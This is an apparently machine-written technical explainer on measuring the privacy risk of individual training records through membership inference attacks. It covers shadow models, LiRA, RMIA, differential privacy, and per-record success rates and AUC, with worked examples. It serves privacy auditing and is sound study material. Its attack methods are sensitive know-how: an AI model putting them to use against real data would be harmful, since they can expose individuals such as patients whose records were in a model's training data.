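# Measuring the privacy risk of a single training example: attack success rates, Fisher information and true and false positive rates

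## Membership inference and the risk to a single training example

Membership inference means using a trained machine-learning model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The record can be a chest X-ray, a row in a shop's database or a paragraph of news text, and whoever attempts the inference already has it. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues (2008) inferred the presence of trace amounts of DNA from published genomic aggregates.

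Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the question to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on 10,000 retail purchase records through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, then attacked the classifiers by submitting records and reading the class probabilities returned. Since they could not look inside the models, they built their own "shadow models" on similar data. They knew which records had gone into each shadow model, so they could learn how outputs for members (records in the training data) differ from outputs for non-members. Their attack had a median accuracy of 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon models, compared with 50% for random guessing when the two groups are the same size. It exceeded 70% on data about hospital stays in Texas.

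### Why a yes or no can be sensitive

The fact that someone's record was in a model's training data often isn't sensitive. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* that it may be harmless if the model learned from a broad sample of the general population. They contrast this with a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in that model's training data had cancer, so anyone who confirms that a person's record was there learns that person's diagnosis.

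Shokri and colleagues also concentrated on members because any useful model allows some inferences about people outside its training data. If a model learns a real correlation between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can make a guess about the health of every person with that trait, including people who never contributed data. A developer can still limit how much more the model reveals about contributors than about everyone else. That additional disclosure is the risk a person takes on by letting someone use their data.

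Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, think the danger is overstated. An attacker who wants to deduce a hidden attribute, such as a salary, can be certain of it only if the training data cover the whole population, and then membership is no secret. They also require an attack to work on accurate models that do not overfit, to be nearly always right when it flags a member, and to take less computation than training the model did. They conclude that existing attacks on realistic models do not meet these conditions. Their point about hidden attributes seems right, but it applies much less to the cancer case, where everyone in the data shares the sensitive fact. The computation an attack needs also matters little to a developer who wants to check a model before releasing it.

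### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the training records, where a higher loss means a worse prediction. Models therefore tend to have lower loss on those records than on fresh ones. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) used this fact alone to build an attack that guesses a record was in the training set whenever its loss is low enough. The attack's success grows with overfitting, which they define as the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records.

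They proved that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible, but not necessary. Experiments by Shokri and colleagues support this. One Amazon model classified all of its training records and 50% of its test records correctly. The Google model had a smaller gap, with 99.9% and 66%, but leaked more about its training data.

Overfitting is also measured as an average gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, and this gap can be small even when a few records affect the model strongly. A typical record resembles many others in the data, so the model predicts it about equally well whether or not it was trained on that record. An unusual record may be the only training example of its kind. Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps against overfitting in their medical models, but an attacker could still infer the membership of a small group of patients almost perfectly.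 The average over all patients did not reveal this.

### The membership game

Researchers make the question precise by turning it into a game that they can repeat. For one chosen record it goes like this:

1. Draw a training set at random from some population, without the chosen record.
2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, add the record to the training set; on tails, leave it out.
3. Train a model on the result.
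4. Hand the model and the record to the attacker, who may know the population and the training method but not how the coin fell.
5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

Yeom and colleagues use a slightly different version of the game, in which the model is trained first and a coin flip then decides whether the attacker receives a random training record or a fresh one. Because the record changes every round, their game measures the average risk across records.

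Most attacks produce a score, for instance the loss with its sign reversed, and the attacker guesses "member" when the score is above a threshold. Take an invented record, record A, and play 200 rounds in which the coin happens to fall evenly:

| | Guess: "member" | Guess: "non-member" | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A in the training data | 84 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) | 100 |
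| Record A left out | 16 (false positives) | 84 (true negatives) | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "member" guesses among the rounds where record A was in the data, here 84 out of 100. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "member" guesses among the rounds where it was not, here 16 out of 100. In symbols, for a score s and a threshold τ:

TPR(τ) = Pr(s > τ | record in), FPR(τ) = Pr(s > τ | record out)

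*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) takes these probabilities over the random draw of the other training records and any randomness in training. Yeom and colleagues call the true positive rate minus the false positive rate the attacker's advantage. For record A it is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, where 0 means the attacker does no better than chance.

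Both rates depend on the threshold. The counts in the table assume that record A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it. The centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them. If the attacker raises the threshold to the centre of the upper curve, true positives drop from 84 to 50 and false positives from 16 to about 2. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For an attacker who guesses blindly, the curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5. A perfect attacker's curve reaches the top left corner and has an AUC of 1.

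In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) prefer these two rates to precision, the share of "member" guesses that are correct, because precision depends on how common members are, which an evaluator often doesn't know. The dependence is strong. If one candidate in ten is a member, as Jebreel and colleagues assume, and attacks on every candidate had the rates in the table, a "member" guess would be right only 37% of the time. The stricter threshold would raise that to about 74%, still below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues ask for.

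### What varies and what stays fixed

An attack's success and error rates are measured over repeated rounds of the membership inference game, so their meaning depends on what changes between rounds. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines four versions of the game that differ in this respect and matches an attack to each.

| Attack | Stays fixed | Changes every round | What the rate describes |
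|---|---|---|---|
| S | Population and training method | Data set, model and record | The training method, averaged over records |
| P | One model | Record | That model, averaged over records |
| R | One record | The other records, training randomness | That record, averaged over data sets |
| D | One record and all the other records | Training randomness | That record within that data set |

All four attacks guess "member" when the loss is lower than it would plausibly be for a non-member. They differ in where the attacker gets the comparison losses. Attack S uses the losses of shadow models on random records with the same label. Attack P runs random records through the target model, the one under attack, and so needs no extra training. Attack R trains many models without the record in question and measures the loss of each on that record. Attack D trains new models on fresh records labelled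 by the target model, to approximate models trained on the target's own data minus the record. Ye and colleagues also describe an idealised attack L, whose attacker knows every other training record and can retrain without the one in question. In each case the attacker picks a tolerable FPR, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the comparison losses fall below it.

The choice of attack greatly changes the measured success rate. On a classifier of shopping records, with the FPR at about 5%, attacks S and P each recognised 6.6% of 500 training records, while attack R recognised 20.4%, attack D 18.0% and attack L 81.6%. All five attacks were tested on the same training records, and most of the difference comes from how much the attacker was unsure about. A low rate can therefore mean that a model leaks little or that the attacker had too little information.

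"The risk" can therefore refer to different things. To measure the risk of a data set or a whole model, an evaluator attacks one model, pools the scores of all members and non-members, and draws a single ROC curve. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) calls this "model-level risk" and reports it as the TPR at a fixed FPR.

The table for record A shows the risk of that record. To measure it, the evaluator keeps the record fixed, trains many models with it and many without it, and counts the attack's true and false positives. Jälkö and colleagues equate this procedure with attack R. Knolle and colleagues applied it to medical data, training 200 target models per data set on random subsets of patients so that each record was in the training data of about half the models.

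Risk can also refer to a record-model pair, such as record A and the one model that a company has released. Record A either was or wasn't in that model's training data, and the attacker's single guess is either right or wrong, so the outcome is not a rate. Guépin and colleagues likewise observe that an evaluation needs some source of randomness, since otherwise the result is binary. An 84% success rate for record A therefore describes the procedure that produced the model, over many runs, most of them hypothetical.

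Guépin and colleagues propose the closest alternative that still yields a rate. They train half the models on the actual training set and half on a copy with the record swapped for another, varying only the random starting weights. Like attack D, this fixes both the record and the data set. They compared it with the usual practice of drawing a new data set for each model, and counted a record as high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. The usual practice missed 94% of the high-risk records for a synthetic data generator trained on 1,000 census-type records, and 40% for an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures. A record may be an outlier in one data set and ordinary in another, and averaging over data sets obscures this difference. The version with the fixed data set is probably more relevant to a developer about to release a particular model.

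Membership inference results also depend on whether near-copies of a left-out example remain in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied news articles that exist in several slightly different copies. They set an attack's threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) using models trained on neither the article nor any of its copies. When the training data contained a copy but not the article itself, the attack still labelled the article a member 99.7% of the time. This problem did not occur for articles without copies. A "member" verdict may therefore mean only that the training data contained something very similar, unless the evaluator includes the same similar records when training models with and without the example.

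### Differential privacy

Differential privacy starts from the same comparison as the game, a training procedure with one record and without it, but it limits the difference in advance and for every possible record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only by the presence of one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

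Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, training would be nearly as likely to produce the same model if any one person had withheld their record. The parameter ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 the factor is 2.72. The parameter δ is a small allowance for this limit to fail, preferably less than one divided by the number of records. Because a membership guess depends on the trained model, the guarantee also limits how well any attacker can do in the membership inference game.

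The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes a random sample of records and computes a separate gradient for each one (the parameter change computed from that record). DP-SGD clips each gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a set limit. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to that limit before updating the parameters.

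The guarantee covers the worst case over all records and data sets, so the same ε applies to record A and to the most ordinary record in the data set. Three families of metric give a figure for record A itself. Attack-based rates come from playing the membership game many times for one record and counting the attacker's correct and incorrect guesses. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) introduced Fisher information loss, which measures how precisely someone could estimate a record's contents from a model trained with random noise. Single-model scores predict which records are most exposed to an attack, without training any shadow models. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) presents one such score, based on a record's loss and its leverage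 (how far its features lie from the rest of the data).

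## Collect scores from models trained with and without the example

A record may have a low loss because it was in the training data or just because it is easy. The loss attack by Yeom and colleagues uses a single threshold for all records, so it cannot separate the two cases. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were in the training data, slightly less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

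To avoid this problem, the evaluator trains many models with a given record and many without it, then compares how confident the two groups are in that record's correct label.

### From training runs to two bell curves

The attack-based metrics in the next two sections all start from the same procedure:

1. Put every record to be measured into one pool.
2. For each shadow model, draw a random half of the pool and train on it, using the target model's architecture and settings. Keep a list of which records went into which model.
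3. Give the record to each shadow model and note p, the probability that the model assigns to the record's correct class.
4. Convert p into a score, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. This function is called the logit.
5. Sort the scores into an IN group, from models that trained on the record, and an OUT group, from models that did not.
6. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each group, and treat each group as a sample from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with those values.
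7. To attack a target model, repeat steps 3 and 4 on it and work out which of the two curves explains its score better.

The same shadow models can be used for every record in the pool, because each model trains on a random half of the pool and each record is therefore in about half of the training sets. With 256 models, each of 50,000 records gets about 128 IN scores and 128 OUT scores. The evaluator doesn't need separate target models either. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained 64 models and attacked each one in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. They knew which records each model was trained on, so they could check all 64 guesses per record.

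Step 4 uses the logit because bell curves fit raw model outputs badly. Confidence values crowd near their limits of 0 and 1, and the loss, which is the negative logarithm of confidence, has a lopsided distribution. The logit stretches both ends of the confidence scale, so a rise from 50% to 54% moves the score by 0.16, while a rise from 95% to 99% moves it by 1.65. Carlini and colleagues found that logit scores were approximately normal. In an attack that compared each record only with its OUT scores, switching from losses to logits raised the share of members recognised from 1.3% to 4.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

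When p is very close to 1, a computer can round 1 − p to zero. Adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes gives the same quantity more accurately, but requires the model's probability for every class. The logit also suits classifiers better than language models, which predict a passage one token at a time and so have no single p. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried several signals and chose the loss.

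### Record A's two curves

We now assume that record A's two bell curves from the previous section have means of 1 for the OUT scores and 3 for the IN scores, both with standard deviation 1. A typical model then gives the correct class a confidence of about 73% if record A was not in its training data and about 95% if it was. The curves overlap. About two thirds of OUT models have a confidence between 50% and 88%, and about two thirds of IN models have one between 88% and 98%.

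The separation d is the gap between the two means divided by their common standard deviation, so for record A it is (3 − 1) / 1 = 2. Published values may use a different formula. For example, Carlini and colleagues divide by the sum of the two standard deviations, which would give record A a value of 1.

### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose a company releases a model whose confidence in record A's correct class is 92.4%. The score is log(0.924 / 0.076) = 2.5. The likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two curves at that score:

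Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N(s; μ, σ²) is the height at s of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The score of 2.5 is half a standard deviation below the IN mean, where the curve's height is 0.352, and one and a half standard deviations above the OUT mean, where the height is 0.130. This score is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if record A was in the training data as if it was not. Someone who started with a 50% probability that record A was in the training data should raise it to 73%, and someone who started with 10% should raise it to 23%.

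This test is the core of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the result that justifies it. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one with the highest true positive rate sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Each score at which the attacker answers "member" adds false positives in proportion to the height of the OUT curve there, and true positives in proportion to the height of the IN curve. The likelihood ratio is therefore the gain in true positive rate per unit of false positive rate. An attacker who accepts a 5% false positive rate does best by answering "member" at the scores with the highest ratios, adding scores in descending order of ratio until the false positive rate reaches 5%. Any other test with the same false positive rate replaces some of those scores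 with scores that have a lower ratio, so its true positive rate is lower.

For record A the ratio simplifies to exp(2(s − 2)). It equals 1 at a score of 2, halfway between the means, and doubles each time the score rises by 0.35. Since the ratio always rises with the score, a threshold on the ratio gives the same guesses as a threshold on the score.

That equivalence no longer holds when the two spreads differ. If the IN standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio would drop below 1 again for scores above about 5.2, because the wide OUT curve falls off more slowly than the narrow IN curve. Extremely high confidence would then count as evidence that record A was left out. This follows from the fitted curves but is hard to believe of a real model, and it shows how much the test relies on those curves far from the data.

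Neyman and Pearson's result also assumes that the attacker knows both distributions exactly. Ideally the attacker would compare how probable the entire trained model is with and without the record, but nobody can write down those distributions for a neural network. LiRA instead uses only the model's score on the record. It is therefore the best test only among attacks that use this score alone, and only to the extent that the bell curves fit the scores.

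Fitting bell curves is still worth the risk when the tolerable false positive rate is very low. Attack R from the previous section sets its threshold by counting, so with N OUT models it cannot aim for a false positive rate below 1/N, and 128 models are too few for a rate of 0.1%. A fitted curve extends past the observed scores, so it can provide thresholds for lower rates. But attack R controls the false positive rate of each record by construction, which LiRA does not, as *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) points out.

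### Online and offline versions

The version of LiRA described so far is called online. It needs IN models, and an outside attacker can train those only after learning which record is in question, so every new batch of records means new training runs. The offline version uses only OUT models, trained once in advance. It measures how unusual the target's score would be for a model that never trained on the record:

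Λ_off = Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For record A, a score of 2.5 gives Φ(1.5) = 0.933. Only 6.7% of OUT models would give the record a score that high, so the attacker leans towards guessing "member".

The offline attacker does not know how far training on a record would move its score. If a second record had the same OUT curve but an IN mean of 6, a score of 2.5 would again give 0.933 offline. But the likelihood ratio would now be 0.007, which is strong evidence that the record was not in the training data.

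The offline attack is probably weaker, relative to the online attack, than Carlini and colleagues reported. They found that, with the same number of shadow models, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two later independent studies found a much larger gap. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUC of 0.55 offline and 0.72 online. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline attack recognised 3.3% of members and the online attack 10.3%.

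A developer measuring their own data has little reason to collect only OUT scores. Training each model on a random half of the data produces both IN and OUT scores without training extra models, and d cannot be calculated without an IN mean.

Training the models takes most of the time. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that a full LiRA run on CIFAR-10 takes around six days with the official code on an A100, a data-centre GPU. These estimates differ more than fivefold, so a developer should time one training run and multiply by the number of models.

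### RMIA and one or two reference models

LiRA needs many models because it estimates a spread for each record from that record's own scores. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) to get its sense of scale from other records instead. It compares the record in question, x, with many records z drawn at random from the population:

LR(x, z) = [P(x|θ) / P(x)] / [P(z|θ) / P(z)]

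P(x|θ) is the target model's confidence in x's correct class, and P(x) is the average confidence of the reference models, which is what Zarifzadeh and colleagues call shadow models. The first bracket therefore measures how much more confident the target is about x than other models are, and the second does the same for z. The attack's score is the share of the z records for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, a number the attacker chooses. With γ = 1, the score is x's percentile among the z records, and a score cutoff of 0.95 should give a false positive rate of about 5%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues set γ to 2 in their experiments because it worked slightly better at low false positive rates.

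P(x) should average over equal numbers of IN and OUT models, but the offline version has only OUT models. It therefore estimates the IN confidence with a linear formula, P_IN = a · P_OUT + (1 − a), which never lowers the confidence and leaves a confidence of 100% unchanged. The attacker chooses a by attacking one reference model with another and keeping the value that works best, which was 0.3 for CIFAR-10.

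If the only reference model gives record A a probability of 73%, the formula estimates 92% for a model trained on record A, slightly below the true 95%. P(x), the average of the 73% and 92% figures, is about 82%. The released model gives record A 92.4%, which is 1.12 times P(x). If 60 of 1,000 population records have a higher ratio, record A's score at γ = 1 is 0.94.

Averages take far fewer models to estimate than spreads do, and the results support this. On CIFAR-10 with one reference model, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA. With two models, RMIA reached 0.70 and online LiRA 0.64. Going from one to 127 OUT models raised RMIA's AUC only to 0.72, but it raised the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% from 1.2% to 4.2%. RMIA also did almost as well with 2,500 population records as with 25,000.

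LiRA and RMIA perform similarly with hundreds of models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.723 for RMIA and 0.720 for LiRA on CIFAR-10, and RMIA had a higher true positive rate at the lowest false positive rates. Hayes and colleagues found LiRA more effective on language models, and Jebreel and colleagues cite other work in which LiRA identifies more members than RMIA when the attacker has more than 128 shadow models.

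RMIA's need for fewer reference models matters less for measuring the risk of a single record than these figures suggest. One or two reference models are enough to attack a released model, but measuring how often the attack is right about record A still takes many target models, some trained on record A and some not. An evaluator who has trained those already has enough models for LiRA. RMIA also makes a slightly different comparison. As Dorseuil and colleagues note, it captures the effect of replacing the record with another, while LiRA captures the effect of removing it. Removal seems the more natural comparison for an evaluator who wants to know what a person risks by contributing their data.

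### How the original results have aged

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with eight earlier attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members, the best earlier attack identified 2.2%, and a plain loss threshold identified none. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks, but the original numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

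An attack's success depends on how the models were trained. Jebreel and colleagues first copied the original set-up. Their CIFAR-10 models classified 93.6% of test pictures correctly, but their average loss on test pictures was 71 times the loss on training pictures. Online LiRA recognised 10.3% of members. The researchers then added stronger image augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) and other standard measures against overfitting. The loss ratio fell to 1.9 and the share of recognised members to 2.7%, while accuracy rose slightly. When they started from a model already trained on a larger image collection, the share was 0.5%. Shadow models therefore have to copy the target's regularisation (its safeguards against overfitting) as well as its architecture, or the IN and OUT curves will describe models trained differently from the target.

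Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to language models, training more than 4,000 of them with up to a billion parameters each. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation. Du and colleagues train a few models to imitate the target's outputs, which serve as OUT models, and then continue training them on selected extra records to learn what membership looks like. Their attack beat LiRA with under 5% of the computation, but its curves are specific to one target model, so they are less suited to describing a training procedure over many runs. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* discusses an attack that avoids retraining by approximating the range of plausible parameter values around the target's own. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still names retraining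 as the main obstacle to routine audits with reference models, and this obstacle also motivates scores that use a single trained model.

### Choices that affect the scores

Published work mostly uses between 64 and 256 shadow models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most data sets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They saw diminishing returns above 64 and a rapid decline in attack performance below it. Aerni and colleagues used 64, Hayes and colleagues 128, Dorseuil and colleagues 200, and Jebreel and colleagues 256. Hayes and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 models improved the AUC by 7.6% in relative terms, and going from 128 to 256 improved it by 0.2%.

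Those curves flatten early because they average over a great many records, so that errors in the individual fits partly cancel. For one record they don't. The standard error of d, with n scores in each group, is roughly √(2/n + d²/(4n)). For record A that gives:

| Shadow models | IN scores | OUT scores | Standard error of d (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 32 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 64 | 64 | 0.22 |
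| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 256 | 128 | 128 | 0.15 |

With 64 models, an evaluator could easily measure record A's separation as 1.5 or 2.5. Around 200 models seems a sensible minimum for a figure about one person's record, though 64 is adequate for a first look at a whole data set. Even with 256 models, the records that an attack picks out at a very low false positive rate change considerably from run to run.

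With few models, a standard deviation calculated from one record's scores is unreliable. Attackers can instead keep separate means for each record but calculate one IN and one OUT standard deviation from all records together. Carlini and colleagues found that this pooling works better below 64 models. With 1,024 models, the attack recognised 8.4% of members with separate standard deviations and 7.9% with pooled ones. Pooling may remain better up to a larger number of models if the models generalise well. In tests by Jebreel and colleagues with measures against overfitting, the attack recognised 3.5% of CIFAR-10 members with pooling and 2.7% without it, even with 256 models.

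Pooling can give the wrong d for a single record. If the pooled standard deviation were 2 while record A's own was 1, the calculated d would be 1 instead of 2. An evaluator with 200 models or more should probably use separate spreads and check that the pooled version ranks the records similarly. Jälkö and colleagues show that drawing every training set from one finite pool makes both spreads look too small, and neither option removes this bias.

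**Augmented queries.** Image models usually train on flipped and shifted copies of each picture, so they may have memorised those copies too. Querying the model with the same kinds of copies gives several scores per record, and LiRA fits a normal distribution with one dimension for each copy. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues identified 5.6% of members with the original picture alone, 7.5% after adding its mirror image, and 8.4% with 18 versions. Using all 162 possible versions did not help further. The copies should match the ones used in training, which a developer knows but an outsider has to guess. Attacks on tabular data with no augmentation normally use a single query.

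Leave-one-out training, which Guépin and colleagues use, changes only the one record between models, but each record needs its own set of models. If each shadow model is instead trained on a random half of the pool, the same models can be used for every record, though each sees only half of the data. In the linear regression model that Dorseuil and colleagues analyse, the expected gap between a record's loss with and without it in training is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the data set. Halving the data would then about double the gap, so scores from random halves may overstate the risk in a model trained on all the data.

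Aerni and colleagues used a design in between. They chose 500 records to audit, included each in half of the models at random, and put the other 49,500 in every training set. Each model therefore trained on nearly all the data, and one batch of models was still enough to audit all 500 records. This design suits a developer who already knows which records to worry about. It also keeps the data set nearly fixed, since about 99% of the training data is the same for every model.

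**Black-box or white-box access.** All of these attacks work with black-box access, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and internal values. A developer has both, but Jebreel and colleagues report that white-box access improves attacks only sometimes and marginally, and that the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. Black-box scores are therefore a reasonable default.

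Confidence scores can mislead when a deployed system distorts them. Aerni and colleagues examined a defence that replaces the model's probabilities with random ones in the same order. LiRA's scores then carry little information, but the predicted labels don't change, so attacks that use only labels can still succeed. An evaluator of such a system has to adapt the attack to the defence, or the scores will reflect the distortion rather than what the model has memorised.

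## Calculate the attack success rate and area under the curve for each example

Once an evaluator has record A's IN and OUT curves, a single number can express its exposure. The most direct choice is the attack success rate (ASR), the probability that an attacker guesses correctly when the record is as likely to be a member as a non-member. The attacker is right in a share TPR of the member cases and a share 1 − FPR of the non-member cases, so

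ASR = ½ · TPR + ½ · (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR)

In the 200 rounds of the membership game for record A, the attacker guessed correctly 84 + 84 = 168 times, so the ASR was 84%.

The difference TPR − FPR is the attacker's advantage, which Yeom and colleagues define as 2 · ASR − 1, so Record A's ASR of 84% gives an advantage of 0.68. The two formulas agree only if members and non-members are equally common. If one candidate in ten is a member, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time, but TPR − FPR is 0.

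### The best possible guess

An attacker who sees one score only has to choose the set S of scores at which to answer "member". Each score in S adds to the TPR in proportion to the height of the IN curve and to the FPR in proportion to the height of the OUT curve, so the advantage, TPR − FPR, is largest when S consists of the scores where the IN curve is higher. This rule is the likelihood ratio test with a threshold of 1.

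The advantage of this best rule has a name in statistics, the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of outcomes:

TV = max over S of [Pr(IN score in S) − Pr(OUT score in S)]

best ASR = (1 + TV) / 2

TV is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. Record A's curves share 31.7% of their area, so TV is 0.683 and the best ASR is 84.1%. The attacker achieves this ASR only with a threshold score of 2. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would recognise 97.7% of the member cases but raise a false alarm in half of the others, and the ASR would be 73.9%.

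The same result holds for different versions of the membership game. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, fix the record and draw the other records at random, as in the game for record A. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) fixes the other records too. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) lets the record vary, so its distance describes the average risk across records. It also gives a more general quantity for when members and non-members have unequal weight.

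All of these proofs use the distance between distributions of whole trained models, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. An evaluator instead measures the distance between the distributions of scores, which cannot be larger because any rule based on scores is also a rule based on models. The ASR of a score-based attack is therefore a lower limit on what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

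Azize and Basu did calculate the full distance for something much simpler than a neural network, the average of each column in a table of n records. Their result holds when the columns are independent and both the table's length and its width are large. The best advantage against a record z is then Φ(√m / 2) − Φ(−√m / 2), with

m = (1/n) · Σ (z_j − μ_j)² / σ_j²

Here μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of column j, and the sum runs over all columns. The value √m plays the same role as d. In a table with 1,000 records and 4,000 columns, a person whose value is one standard deviation from the mean in every column has m = 4 and √m = 2. An attacker who sees only the 4,000 column averages can guess that person's membership with 84% accuracy. People whose values are closer to the column means are harder to detect.

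The formula also gives the ASR under two common protections. If the publisher averages only a random quarter of the records, m falls to a quarter of its value and the ASR falls to 69%. If the publisher adds enough noise to double each column's variance, m halves and the ASR falls to 76%.

### Formulas for bell curves

When the IN and OUT scores follow normal curves of equal width, the best threshold is halfway between the means. Each mean is then d/2 standard deviations from it, and the two kinds of error are equally likely, which gives

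ASR = Φ(d/2)

The AUC is also the probability that a random IN score exceeds a random OUT score. The difference between two such scores is itself normal. Measured in units of the common standard deviation, it has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so it is positive with probability

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

| Separation d | Best ASR | Advantage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.20 | 0.638 |
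| 1 | 69.1% | 0.38 | 0.760 |
| 2 (record A) | 84.1% | 0.68 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.87 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.95 | 0.998 |

When the widths are equal, the two metrics always rank records in the same order, but they measure success at different tasks. Record A's AUC of 0.921 is the probability that an attacker given two models, one trained with the record and one without, correctly identifies which is which. Its ASR of 84.1% applies to the more realistic case of an attacker who has only one model. The AUC is larger than the ASR for any d above zero, so reading it as a success rate overestimates the risk. For example, Guépin and colleagues counted a record as high-risk above an AUC of 0.8, which corresponds to an ASR of 72%.

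If the curves have different widths, the AUC becomes

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Suppose record A's IN standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1. The AUC would rise to 0.963. The ASR has no equally short formula, but it is easy to compute from the two scores where the curves cross, 2.17 and 5.16. The attacker answers "member" between these scores and "non-member" otherwise, which gives an ASR of 91.5%.

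Jälkö and colleagues note that this AUC formula applies to an attacker who puts a threshold on the score itself, and they derive a longer formula for an attacker who uses the likelihood ratio. Both formulas give 0.963 in the example above, but they can differ a lot when training changes the spread of a record's scores more than their mean. If the means were equal and the standard deviations were 0.5 with the record in the training set and 1 without it, the simple formula would give 0.5, as if the record were safe. An attacker using the likelihood ratio would answer "member" for scores near the shared mean, with an AUC of 0.705 and an ASR of 66%. Such records are probably uncommon, since training on a record usually raises the model's confidence in it, but an evaluator can easily check for them by comparing the two standard deviations.

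### How many models the estimates need

An evaluator can obtain the ASR by counting correct guesses or by putting an estimated d into the formula. A count over N models has a standard error of √(ASR · (1 − ASR) / N). For the formulas, the standard error of d carries over in proportion to the slope of the curve at that point:

SE(ASR) ≈ ½ · N(d/2; 0, 1) · SE(d)

SE(AUC) ≈ (1/√2) · N(d/√2; 0, 1) · SE(d)

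As before, N(x; 0, 1) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. With half of the models trained on record A, this gives:

| Models | SE of ASR, counted | SE of ASR, formula | SE of AUC, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6 points | 3.7 points | 0.032 |
| 128 | 3.2 points | 2.6 points | 0.022 |
| 200 | 2.6 points | 2.1 points | 0.018 |
| 256 | 2.3 points | 1.9 points | 0.016 |

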